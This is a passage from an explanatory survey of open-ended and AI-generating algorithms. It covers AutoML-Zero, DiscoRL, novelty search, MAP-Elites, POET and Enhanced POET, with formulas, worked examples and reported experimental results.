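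Clune reports that, on simple tasks, such networks have learned when to explore and when to use what they already know. They have also passed tests meant to detect planning with an internal model of the world, though Clune calls the tests imperfect. But everything the network learns on a task has to fit in its memory. Clune helped develop one remedy, which lets part of each weight change while the network is working. A deep network with the kind of neuromodulation described earlier learned 600 tasks in sequence without losing its old skills.

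### AutoML-Zero: starting from arithmetic

Both methods begin with a neural network, but *AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues, did not. It searched over short programs with three parts: one to set up memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. Each line applied a basic mathematical operation to numbers, vectors or matrices. The programs began empty, and evolution added, deleted and altered lines.

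The search discovered small two-layer neural networks and how to train them by gradient descent. When it ran directly on simplified image tasks, the best programs also used techniques that researchers had developed separately, such as normalising gradients and averaging weights over time. When training data was scarce, the search found methods resembling dropout, in which random noise keeps a network from memorising its training examples.

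Random search did much worse than evolution here because almost every random sequence of operations is useless. This is the reverse of Li and Talwalkar's result, because removing human knowledge from the search space left far more for the search to do. As a result, the evolved programs solved only small problems that researchers had handled well for decades.

### DiscoRL: a reinforcement learning rule found by machine

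Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind, searched for a learning rule at a much larger scale and published the result in *Nature*. They called it DiscoRL. A human-designed algorithm such as DQN trains a network to estimate the future reward for each action. It moves the estimate toward a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $Q(s', a')$ is the current estimate for action $a'$ in the next situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. People decided that the network should predict future reward, and they wrote this formula for correcting it.

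DiscoRL leaves both decisions to the outer loop. Each agent outputs a policy and extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces targets for both the policy and the predictions. The agent then updates its own network to move its outputs toward those targets. The outer loop searched for the weights of the meta-network, which is the learning rule.

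The meta-network's weights start out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. Many agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment, and all use the same meta-network. After several updates, the outer loop measures how well the agents perform and uses gradients to compute how changing the meta-network would have improved the result. When discovery ends, the learning rule is fixed and can train new agents from scratch.

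The team produced two versions. They discovered Disco57 using the 57 games of the Atari benchmark, and Disco103 using those games plus two collections of harder environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30, for a total of 103. According to *GREMLIN*, discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores, and Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps of play.

On Atari, Disco57 averaged 13.86 (leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores), where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. It beat every existing rule, including that of MuZero, DeepMind's strongest human-designed system for these games. The search had used the same games to find Disco57, so tests on other environments are more informative. On ProcGen and DMLab-30, which the search had not used, agents trained with Disco57 outperformed several leading algorithms. Oh and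 colleagues then tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Disco103 reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban.

The predictions proved useful. Some anticipate large rewards, and others anticipate how uncertain the policy's choice of action will be a little later, though no one had specified either as a target.

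In the earlier *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh (2020) trained a rule only on toy environments and found that it could still learn Atari games to a non-trivial level. By 2025, Oh and colleagues were using more environments and harder ones, and they found that both changes improved the rule.

In a small independent test, *GREMLIN* compared agents trained with Disco103 and with DQN on six human-designed tasks, using small networks and 4 million steps each. Disco103 scored higher on two Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest, and lower on the other four tasks. Two of those four, swinging a jointed arm up to a target height and landing a spacecraft, were not among the 103 environments. On the spacecraft task, Disco103 averaged 94 points and DQN 188. The agents read the games' memory instead of the screen and trained for a small fraction of the usual time, conditions far from those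 for which DeepMind developed the rule. The test therefore does not contradict the *Nature* results, but it is evidence that the rule's advantage depends on the setting.

It is also unclear how the rule performs when a teammate is learning too. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises this question and points out that the rule's training environments had a single learner. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe "a severe lack of comparison" between methods for finding such rules. Li and Talwalkar had made a similar complaint about architecture search six years earlier.

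### Evolving an optimizer with language models

DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, which is hard to read, but a language model can write a rule as ordinary code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for black-box optimizers, programs that look for a function's lowest value using only the results of the inputs they try. These optimizers don't train neural networks by gradient descent, so the work is related to the second pillar but falls outside it. They do contain a small neural network that learns how to steer the search.

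A task agent edits the optimizer's code, and a hyper agent rewrites both the task agent's instructions and its own. The system then trains and tests the new optimizer, stores it in a tree of all versions, and picks a version from the tree to modify next. In a 100-round run, the score rose from 0.877 to 0.920 at round 4 and then stalled. It jumped to 0.971 at round 63, after the hyper agent had told the task agent to give the network information about its progress and to combine the optimizer with local search.

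In the final test on 16 functions kept out of training, the evolved optimizer averaged 0.967, where 1 is perfect, and the best human-designed one scored 0.894. Yu and colleagues describe this as a 121.7% improvement because they measure both scores from the 0.834 of CMA-ES, a standard optimizer that came last. The new optimizer closed about 69% of the gap between the best human-designed optimizer and a perfect score, which is still a large gain.

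The phrase "from zero" in the paper's subtitle is an overstatement, because the search started from a working optimizer with a trained network. In the same test, this starting template scored 0.883, higher than every human-designed competitor except the best. The language model had also learned from published research on optimization. AutoML-Zero, which starts from empty programs, comes much closer to starting from zero, but it achieved far less.

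### Who chooses the tasks

In all these experiments, people chose the tasks used to judge the candidates. Zoph and Le chose photographs and text, Oh and colleagues chose 103 environments, and Yu and colleagues chose a standard set of test functions. These choices affect what the search finds. An architecture search won't select for better memory if its tests never require it, and a learning rule developed only on short games may stop exploring too early in long ones. DiscoRL's improvement with more varied environments suggests that better tasks could matter as much as a better search method.

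Even when training tasks are generated automatically, human design still influences which ones are used. *GREMLIN* added a randomly generated game to its training set only if a version of DQN, a human-designed learning algorithm, could learn to beat simple strategies on it, such as repeating one action.

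## Why such searches keep more than the best candidate

Even with well-chosen tasks, a search needs a rule for deciding which candidates to build on. Keeping only the highest scorer can leave the search stuck at a local optimum, as it did in the photo-sorting example. Researchers in evolutionary computation have developed several alternatives.

### When the score points the wrong way

Sometimes a score gives no guidance. Clune borrows an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium fails completely, so the test cannot separate a promising lineage from a hopeless one until something about as clever as a child already exists.

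A deceptive score is worse, because it rewards steps in the wrong direction. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person tries to pull their fingers out. Pulling looks like progress, but the person has to push their fingers further in first to escape. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. As a rule of thumb, they expect more ambitious goals to involve more deception. Clune applies this to general AI, arguing that even with a good measure of intelligence, a search that maximised it would probably get stuck on a poor local optimum.

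The candidates that lead to a goal, called its stepping stones, may look nothing like it. Stanley came to this view through Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing one from a set of 15 variations. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, he was breeding a picture of an alien face when its eyes drifted downwards and began to look like wheels, and after a few more choices the picture had become a sports car.

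*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports that most of the complex pictures on the site Picbreeder had close ancestors that did not resemble them. When researchers set finished pictures as goals for the site's algorithm, it could not effectively breed them again. That comparison also replaced human choices with an automatic score, so it does not isolate the effect of having a goal. But visitors who aimed for a particular kind of picture often failed too.

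### Novelty search

If nobody can identify the stepping stones in advance, a search can collect anything new. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignores the goal, except to check whether a candidate has reached it, and scores each candidate $x$ by how unusual its behaviour is:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ candidates whose behaviour is most similar to that of $x$, and dist measures how different two behaviours are. Suppose $k$ is 3 and a robot's behaviour is the place where it stops. A robot whose three nearest neighbours stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres away scores 2. One whose neighbours stopped 6, 8 and 10 metres away scores 8 and is more likely to have offspring, even if it stopped further from the goal. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of candidates that were very novel when they first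 appeared, so a candidate that repeats old behaviour tends to score low.

The distance compares behaviour because networks with different weights often behave alike. Many settings of the weights make a walking robot fall over immediately. Novelty search rewards the first few ways of falling, but after that a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated wheeled robots in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. The ordinary search scored each robot by its final straight-line distance from the goal, while novelty search compared only the robots' final positions. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs and the ordinary search in 3. Random selection solved it in 4, so scoring by distance gave no advantage there. In an easier maze both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average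 and the ordinary search about 56,000.

The result depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and the ordinary search in 2. A robot could now stop somewhere new by driving into empty space at a slightly different angle, without getting any better at navigating mazes.

Novelty search also depended on how people defined behaviour. When the only recorded behaviour was a robot's distance from the goal, the search solved the closed maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in very different places could count as identical. With another crude definition, which divided the maze into 16 squares and recorded only the robot's final square, the search was about three times slower but still found solutions. So novelty search removes the need for a score that leads to the goal, but someone still has to decide which differences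 in behaviour matter.

### Quality diversity and MAP-Elites

Novelty search also does little to make robots good at anything. Once the search has found a clumsy way of walking, a faster version of the same walk may hardly count as new. Clune points out that animals in nature compete within their niche, so faster cheetahs replace slower ones. Adding novelty and performance together in one score helps a search escape local optima, but the search still tends to end with a few similar solutions.

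Quality diversity algorithms look for the best candidate of each kind. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as follows:

1. A person chooses a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells.
2. The program generates some random candidates, tests them and places each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the best.
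3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there, called the cell's elite.
4. It tests the copy and finds the matching cell, which may be a different one. If that cell is empty or its elite performs worse, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the program discards the copy. It then returns to step 3.

The table follows a search for fast walking robots on a grid of four cells, with invented speeds in metres per second.

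| Changed copy | Tall, heavy | Tall, light | Short, heavy | Short, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | empty |
| Short, heavy robot gets a thinner body: now light, speed 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | **0.4** |
| Short, light robot gets longer legs: now tall, speed 1.0 | 1.2 | **1.0** | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Tall, heavy robot gets wider feet: speed 1.1, discarded | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
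| Tall, light robot gets a bigger motor: now heavy, speed 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The robot with a speed of 0.4 is the slowest in the table, and a program that kept only the fastest design would have discarded it. This search keeps it because no other robot was in its cell. Its long-legged copy then replaces the tall, light robot, which may have been at a local optimum, and a copy of that copy becomes the fastest robot overall.

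Goal switching means moving a solution found for one task to another task, where it replaces a worse one. Clune compares this to the invention of the microwave oven, which grew out of radar. Rewarding engineers for devices that heated food slightly faster would not have produced the microwave.

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm on small neural networks that had to detect patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image. The grid arranged networks by their wiring cost and by how far they divided into separate modules. With the same number of trials, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid and also found a better single network, although only the ordinary algorithm was designed to find one. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen elites and found that their lineages had often passed through many parts of the grid. They presented these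 results as preliminary and planned to repeat every experiment. They also cite a more direct test of goal switching by Nguyen and colleagues, in which one search over the whole grid found better elites than separate searches for each cell.

A varied collection can be useful in itself. In a study published in *Nature*, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to build a repertoire of ways for a robot to walk. When the robot was damaged, it could take a minute or two to search the repertoire and find one that still worked.

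Archives also help with games that rarely give rewards. Go-Explore, a program from Uber's AI laboratory, stores each situation it reaches in a game and the actions that led there. It then returns to a stored situation and explores from it at random. According to Quanta Magazine, Go-Explore beat the human world record on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of keys and locked doors that most learning algorithms had failed at. The agents described later that rewrite their own code also keep archives.

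The disadvantage of MAP-Elites, as Mouret (2018) acknowledges in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, is that it needs a great many trials. With ten ranges per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. Mouret's remedy relies on elites having much in common even when they behave differently, which lets a search concentrate on the designs they share.

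### Problems that evolve with their solutions

Novelty search and MAP-Elites eventually run out of interesting things to find, because people set the problem in advance and it doesn't change. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, expect this to happen within days of starting a run, since a problem such as walking has only so many sensible solutions. In nature, by contrast, solutions create new problems, as when gazelles created a niche for cheetahs.

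Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, built a simple system of this kind. They evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that steered robots through them. A maze could reproduce only if at least one network solved it, and a network could reproduce only if it solved at least one maze. Each of these rules is a minimal criterion, which Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, describe as the least that an organism must do before it may reproduce. They contrast it with the usual emphasis on competition.

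Suppose a copy of a maze gains an extra wall. The new maze can reproduce only if some network can solve it, and its offspring may be harder still. The networks also gain new mazes in which to pass their own test. Nobody has to score the mazes for difficulty or choose which one comes next. A single run produced a wide variety of mazes and successful routes through them, and the mazes became more complex.

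The weakness is that the method does not push networks to master mazes. A network that barely solves one maze passes, just like one that solves fifty quickly. When Uber introduced POET, it noted that the earlier method does not explicitly optimise solutions within their environments. POET, the subject of the next section, adds this training.

The system also produces only mazes and robots that solve them. Stanley and colleagues imagine letting it run for a billion years and returning to find mazes the size of the solar system, with robots that can solve them. They say it is unclear how far this would satisfy the most ambitious aims of open-endedness.

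### What "open-ended" means

Stanley and colleagues add to the earlier informal definition that the new things should become more complex. They regard open-endedness as a matter of degree and partly of viewpoint. For example, gears on a bicycle are a clever innovation only where there are hills and people who want to climb them.

Attempts to measure open-endedness have had mixed success. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced statistics to measure it, and a simulated world called Geb later met their highest standard. Yet Stanley and colleagues write that anyone watching such worlds could see how far they were from nature, since creatures learned to chase each other and little else of interest happened.

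*Why Open-Endedness Matters* (2019) called it a grand challenge to formalise open-endedness as an algorithm. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, attempted something more modest, a definition that could be used to recognise an open-ended system. An observer watches the system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

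$$\text{Novel:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnable:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The first condition means that, for any future product the observer considers, a less predictable one will come later. The second means that seeing more products always makes the remaining ones easier to predict. In physics, for example, someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations surprising and quantum mechanics more so, but studying Maxwell's equations would make quantum mechanics less surprising.

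Static on a television fails the first condition. A viewer can learn how often each kind of dot appears, but the remaining unpredictability is due to chance and is no greater in later frames than in earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second condition, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help a viewer predict the next one.

A single finished game of Go is also not open-ended, since nothing comes after the last move. But Hughes and colleagues count the series of players that AlphaGo produced during training as open-ended for human experts. The players' moves surprised the experts, who could improve their results against AlphaGo by studying those moves, while further training kept producing players that could beat the experts.

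How long an encyclopedia stays novel and learnable depends partly on the reader's memory. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading a fixed copy of Wikipedia in order of increasing difficulty. The articles stay novel and learnable until the reader begins to forget earlier ones. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder, so having read more articles no longer helps. If the encyclopedia covers only a narrow subject, the reader may instead finish it and run out of new material. A growing encyclopedia could avoid running out if its new articles kept introducing new ideas, but it would not improve the reader's memory.

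One could object, based on these cases, that the definition describes the observer as much as the system. An oracle that knew the perfect strategy for Go and judged each version of the program by its results against that strategy would find none of them novel. An average player would be surprised sooner than an expert but would eventually be unable to learn from the program's strange style. The same series of programs is therefore open-ended for the expert but not for the oracle.

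Hughes and colleagues reply first that whether a system is open-ended has an objective answer once the observer is fixed. An experimenter can test whether a system is open-ended for people by measuring how well they predict its products, though someone still has to choose which people to test.

Their second reply is that all reasonable observers might eventually agree. They suggest defining reasonable observers as those whose predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every explanation a computer could express and favours the simpler ones. This reply is weaker because no real observer can carry out the method exactly, and because the method, given enough time, would predict the output of any deterministic program almost perfectly. Ideal observers might therefore agree only that no such program stays surprising forever. For practical tests, Hughes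 and colleagues propose asking people or language models to judge whether a system's products are novel and learnable.

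## POET: inventing problems and solving them together

POET adds training to minimal criterion coevolution. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and, in the same run, trains walkers to cross them. Stanley and Clune were the senior members of the team, which worked at Uber's AI laboratory.

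POET addresses only the third of Clune's three pillars, and only in part. The program designs the courses, but people chose the reward, the walker's body, the architecture of its network and the learning algorithm.

### The walker and its courses

Wang and colleagues adapted the walker, a two-dimensional figure with a body and two legs, from a standard test environment released by OpenAI. A small neural network controls the motors in its hips and knees. The network receives 24 numbers, of which ten are distances measured by rangefinders and the rest describe the position and movement of the body. It has two layers of 40 units, with about 2,800 numbers that training adjusts.

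At each step, a walker that stays on its feet earns the reward

$$r = 130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta\varphi - 0.00035\,\tau$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance it moves forward, $\Delta\varphi$ is the change in the tilt of its body and $\tau$ is the force its motors apply. A fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. Otherwise the attempt lasts until the walker reaches the far end or has used 2,000 steps. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230, which in practice requires a reasonably efficient way of walking.

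A short list of numbers sets the height of a course's stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its stairs, and the roughness of its ground. Some of these are ranges. If the range for stump height is 0 to 0.4, the program gives each stump a random height between those limits. It also stores the starting point of its random number generator so it can rebuild the same course later.

POET pairs each course with a walker. It begins with a single pair: flat ground and a network with random weights. It then repeatedly creates new courses, trains each walker on its own course, and tries walkers on the courses of other pairs.

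### How POET adds a course

Every so often, POET goes through the following procedure:

1. It finds the courses whose walkers score at least 200. These courses may reproduce. A walker with that score can usually reach the end, even if it falls short of the 230 needed to solve the course.
2. It makes up to 512 changed copies, or children, of these courses. A change might raise or lower a limit on stump height by 0.2, or one on gap width by 0.4. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's walker.
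3. It tests that walker on the child, and discards the child if the score is below 50 or above 300.
4. It ranks the remaining children by novelty, using the formula from novelty search. The distance here is between the lists of numbers that describe two courses, and POET averages it over the five most similar courses, past or present.
5. Starting with the most novel child, it tries all the current walkers on the new course and gives the course the best one. It then applies the limits of 50 and 300 again. It stops when it has admitted a set number of children, and removes the oldest pairs if there are now too many.

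Suppose a walker scores 240 on a course with low stumps, so the course is allowed to reproduce. The table shows the first check applied to three of its child courses, with invented scores.

| Change to the course | Score of the parent's walker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly lower stumps | 310 | Discarded as too easy |
| Taller stumps and much rougher ground | 20 | Discarded as too hard |
| A few narrow gaps | 140 | Kept for now |

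No walker has solved the course with gaps, so minimal criterion coevolution would reject it. POET accepts it because a score of 140 suggests that a walker could learn the rest with training.

The second check can still remove the course. If a walker from another course has practised on gaps and scores 305, the new course is too easy for the population as a whole, and POET discards it. If the best walker scores 190, that walker starts training on the new course.

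People set these thresholds to suit this reward formula. A different kind of environment would need different thresholds or another kind of test.

### Evolution strategies

POET trains its walkers with evolution strategies, in a version that Tim Salimans and colleagues popularized in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Evolutionary methods often run the outer loop of a search, but this one runs POET's inner loop, adjusting the weights of one walker on one course. A single update is

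$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\left(E_1\epsilon_1 + E_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + E_n\epsilon_n\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the walker's list of weights. The program makes $n$ copies of the walker and adds $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to the weights of copy $i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers and $\sigma$ controls the size of the changes. Each copy attempts the course and gets a score, $E_i$. The program then moves the original weights toward the changes that scored well, with $\alpha$ as the learning rate.

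Suppose a network has a single weight, currently 3, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. The random numbers 1 and −1 produce copies with weights 3.1 and 2.9, which score 52 and 48. Multiplying each score by its random number and adding the results gives 52 − 48 = 4. Dividing by $n\sigma$, which is 0.2, gives 20, an estimate of how fast the score rises with the weight. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the weight increases by 0.2 to 3.2.

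In POET, $n$ is 512 and all the weights are changed in every copy. A helpful change to one weight may therefore occur alongside harmful changes to others. Over many copies, the effects of these accompanying changes partly cancel out, leaving the changes that tend to raise the score. The program also replaces the raw scores with ranks so that one unusually lucky attempt cannot dominate the sum. Because the method uses only each copy's total score, it does not need to identify which of up to 2,000 movements produced the reward.

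In 2019 evolution strategies seemed suitable only for fairly small networks. Earlier users had needed 10,000 or more copies per step for networks with at most a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same update, with 30 copies, to adjust every weight in language models with billions of weights. In one test, a puzzle, models had to combine given numbers to reach a target. A model with 7 billion weights improved from 31.2% correct to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning result was 55.1%.

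*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reduced the memory and computation further with EGGROLL, a version that uses a simpler kind of random change. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) then halved the number of tests needed for each random change. In experiments with models of up to 14 billion weights, the new version did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none, given the same training time. POET's training method therefore does not limit it to tiny networks. Wang and colleagues also point out that other reinforcement learning algorithms could replace that method.

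### Transfer and the kneeling walker

The third part of POET is transfer, its form of goal switching. At regular intervals, POET tests every walker on every other course. It also tests each walker after one training step on the new course, in case a useful skill needs a small adjustment. If the best candidate scores higher than the course's current walker, a copy of the candidate replaces that walker.

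*POET* (Wang, Stanley and Clune, 2019) gives the scores for one case in which this helped. By iteration 400, the walker on flat ground had learned to move forward on bent knees without fully standing up, and scored 298. The flat course then produced a child course with small stumps. The kneeling walker often stumbled there, but it scored 207, which was within the limits for a new course.

Over several hundred iterations, the walker on the stump course learned to stand up and jump over the obstacles. By iteration 1,175 it was scoring 304. POET then transferred it back to the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling walker and scored 311. Further training adapted its upright gait to level ground and raised its score to 349.

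Wang and colleagues also trained the original kneeling walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without transfer. It scored only 309 and did not substantially change its gait. Kneeling worked well enough on flat ground to be a local optimum, but it worked badly on stumps, so training on the harder course led to a better solution for the easier one. Starting again from different random weights might also have produced an upright walker without transfer.

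### Comparisons with direct training

Wang and colleagues next tested whether POET's courses could have been solved without POET. In the first comparison, they took difficult courses that POET had created and solved, most of them from runs with a single type of obstacle, and trained new walkers directly on each course from random weights. They did five training runs per course, each lasting up to 16,000 steps of evolution strategies.

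| Course | Best score in five direct runs |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Steep stairs | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

POET's walkers scored above 230 on all of these courses. The directly trained walkers had mostly learned to stop. On the course with wide gaps, one slowly lowered a foot to the bottom of the first gap and balanced there until time ran out. Because a fall carries a 100-point penalty, standing still scored better than a failed jump. Evolution strategies had already done well on the standard version of this environment, which has similar but easier obstacles, so the failures can't be explained simply by the method being too weak to train a walker.

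Direct training is a weak baseline because a person would normally start a learner on something easier, so the second comparison used a curriculum. A new walker began on flat ground, and whenever it scored 200, the program made the course harder. Each obstacle setting had an equal chance of staying the same or moving one step toward its value in the target course. The walker received as many training steps as POET had used on the target and the sequence of courses that led to it.

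The targets came from three full runs of POET. Each run kept up to 20 pairs, lasted up to 25,200 iterations and took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues classed a course as challenging if it met one of three criteria: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4 units, a maximum gap width of at least 6 units, or roughness of at least 4.5. These thresholds are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in OpenAI's standard hard version. Courses that met two criteria were classed as very challenging, and those that met all three as extremely challenging.

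The researchers chose six target courses from each run, two each at the challenging, very challenging and extremely challenging levels, and ran the curriculum five times on each target. It often solved the challenging courses but failed on the harder ones. On average, POET itself solved a challenging course 638 iterations after creating it, and an extremely challenging one after 2,178.

### What happened without transfer

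A third experiment tested the value of transfer. In each full run, POET tested a batch of candidates from other courses as replacements for a course's current walker about 19,000 times, and 49% to 54% of these tests led to a replacement. That figure alone is weak evidence that transfer helps, because a walker's score varies from one attempt to the next and two about equally good walkers could replace each other without any progress.

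Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfer switched off. None of these runs solved an extremely challenging course, while all three runs with transfer had. The runs without transfer also covered less of the range of possible courses. To measure coverage, Wang and colleagues picked 3,000 random courses, 1,000 from each difficulty level, and calculated how far each was from the nearest course that a run had created and solved.

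### Enhanced POET: novelty as a change in ranking

The first version of POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle. Its measure of novelty compared those same few settings, so it would not work for worlds described in another way. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced both the obstacle settings and the novelty measure.

In the new version, a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) draws the landscape. It takes a horizontal position as input and outputs the height of the ground there. The program evaluates it at successive positions to draw the whole course. The first networks are very simple and produce flat or sloping ground. Mutations then add connections and units, some of which use functions such as sine waves, so the landscapes can become more intricate. In principle, a large enough network can draw any landscape.

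These networks make novelty harder to measure, because two networks with very different connections may draw almost the same hill, and a small change to one connection may alter the entire course. The new measure, "Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization" (PATA-EC), depends only on how well different walkers do on each course. A course is novel if it ranks the walkers in an unusual order.

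To calculate how different two courses are, the program tests all current and archived walkers on each course. It raises very low scores to a floor and lowers very high ones to a ceiling, because differences between walkers that all fail, or all succeed easily, are little evidence of what can be learned there. It then ranks the walkers on each course, spaces the ranks evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and measures the straight-line distance between the two lists of ranks.

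The following example uses three walkers and invented scores. One walker keeps a leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

| Course | Fast walker | Cautious walker | Walker with a raised leg | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 290 | 250 | 180 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Gentle hills | 260 | 210 | 120 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 60 | 150 | 240 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

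The hills lower every score but leave the order unchanged, so the distance from flat ground is 0. The stumps reverse the order, and the distance is

$$\sqrt{(0.5-(-0.5))^2 + (0-0)^2 + (-0.5-0.5)^2} \approx 1.41$$

POET would therefore count the stumps as novel but not the hills, even though the hills are harder than flat ground. This measure works in any environment that scores agents. But it depends on which walkers exist, so if they all had similar gaits, it could miss a difference that would matter to a walker with another gait.

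When Wang and colleagues tried the new, more general measure on the original obstacle courses, POET needed 82% more training steps to reach the same variety and difficulty as it did with the measure designed for those courses.

A stricter transfer rule offset some of the extra computation. A candidate now has to beat the highest of the current walker's five most recent scores, first without further training and then again after a training step on the new course. POET runs that step only if the candidate passes the first test. The share of attempts that led to a replacement fell from about 50% to 22%, and POET reached the same difficulty with 20% fewer training steps. This suggests that many of the original replacements were probably due to luck.

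### Comparisons on the new landscapes

Wang and colleagues ran Enhanced POET five times, with 40 active pairs and 60,000 iterations per run. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. They took three target courses from each run, one solved near the beginning, one near the middle and one near the end, each time picking the course with the lowest initial score from that part of the run.

They then tried to solve the 15 targets in other ways, using both evolution strategies and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. With each algorithm, they trained walkers both directly and with a curriculum that began with flat ground and raised the landscape to its full height in steps of 2%. They made five attempts for every combination of target, algorithm and training method, for a total of 300 training runs.

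Both algorithms could solve early targets but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones, with or without the curriculum. POET had solved the same courses using evolution strategies, so the difference came from its search around that training method. In an accompanying article for Uber's website (2020), Wang and colleagues conclude that optimization algorithms may be able to solve some hard problems only inside an open-ended search like POET.

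### Counting new problems

An open-ended search has no target, so the usual measures of progress do not apply. Wang and colleagues proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy when POET created it, judged against every walker in the run up to that point, and if some walker later solved it. The second condition prevents POET from raising the count with impossible courses.

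The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the later courses being harder, which means they take longer to solve and delay the next generation.

This comparison changed the algorithm and the landscapes together, so it cannot separate their effects. Wang and colleagues attribute the original POET's plateau to its limited set of obstacles. This seems likely, because it could only make the same stumps and gaps larger or mix them in new proportions.

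ANNECS also counts every new course equally. If each walker can handle only a narrow range of terrain, a course may be new to all of them without requiring a more advanced skill. A rising count is therefore good evidence that the system is still finding problems it can learn to solve, but weaker evidence that its walkers are becoming more capable overall.

Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) found an earlier slowdown when they ran Enhanced POET for *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*. They used 20 active pairs instead of 40 to save computation. With the standard walker network, the number of solved courses grew more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. A smaller network solved fewer courses. When the networks could gain units and connections during the run, the best version kept solving new courses at a steady rate.

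Nasir and colleagues' result suggests that the walkers' neural networks, as well as their world, can limit an open-ended search. A fixed network may eventually be too small for the next problem, however many problems the landscape generator can produce. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers could run each version only twice, since each run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor-hours.

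### Targets that POET had already reached

Wang and colleagues compared POET with direct training only on courses that POET had already solved, so POET could not fail on any of them. Direct training might solve some courses that POET never finds. The 2019 paper acknowledges that POET "cannot guarantee reaching a particular preconceived target", so it may not produce a walker for the specific course someone needs.

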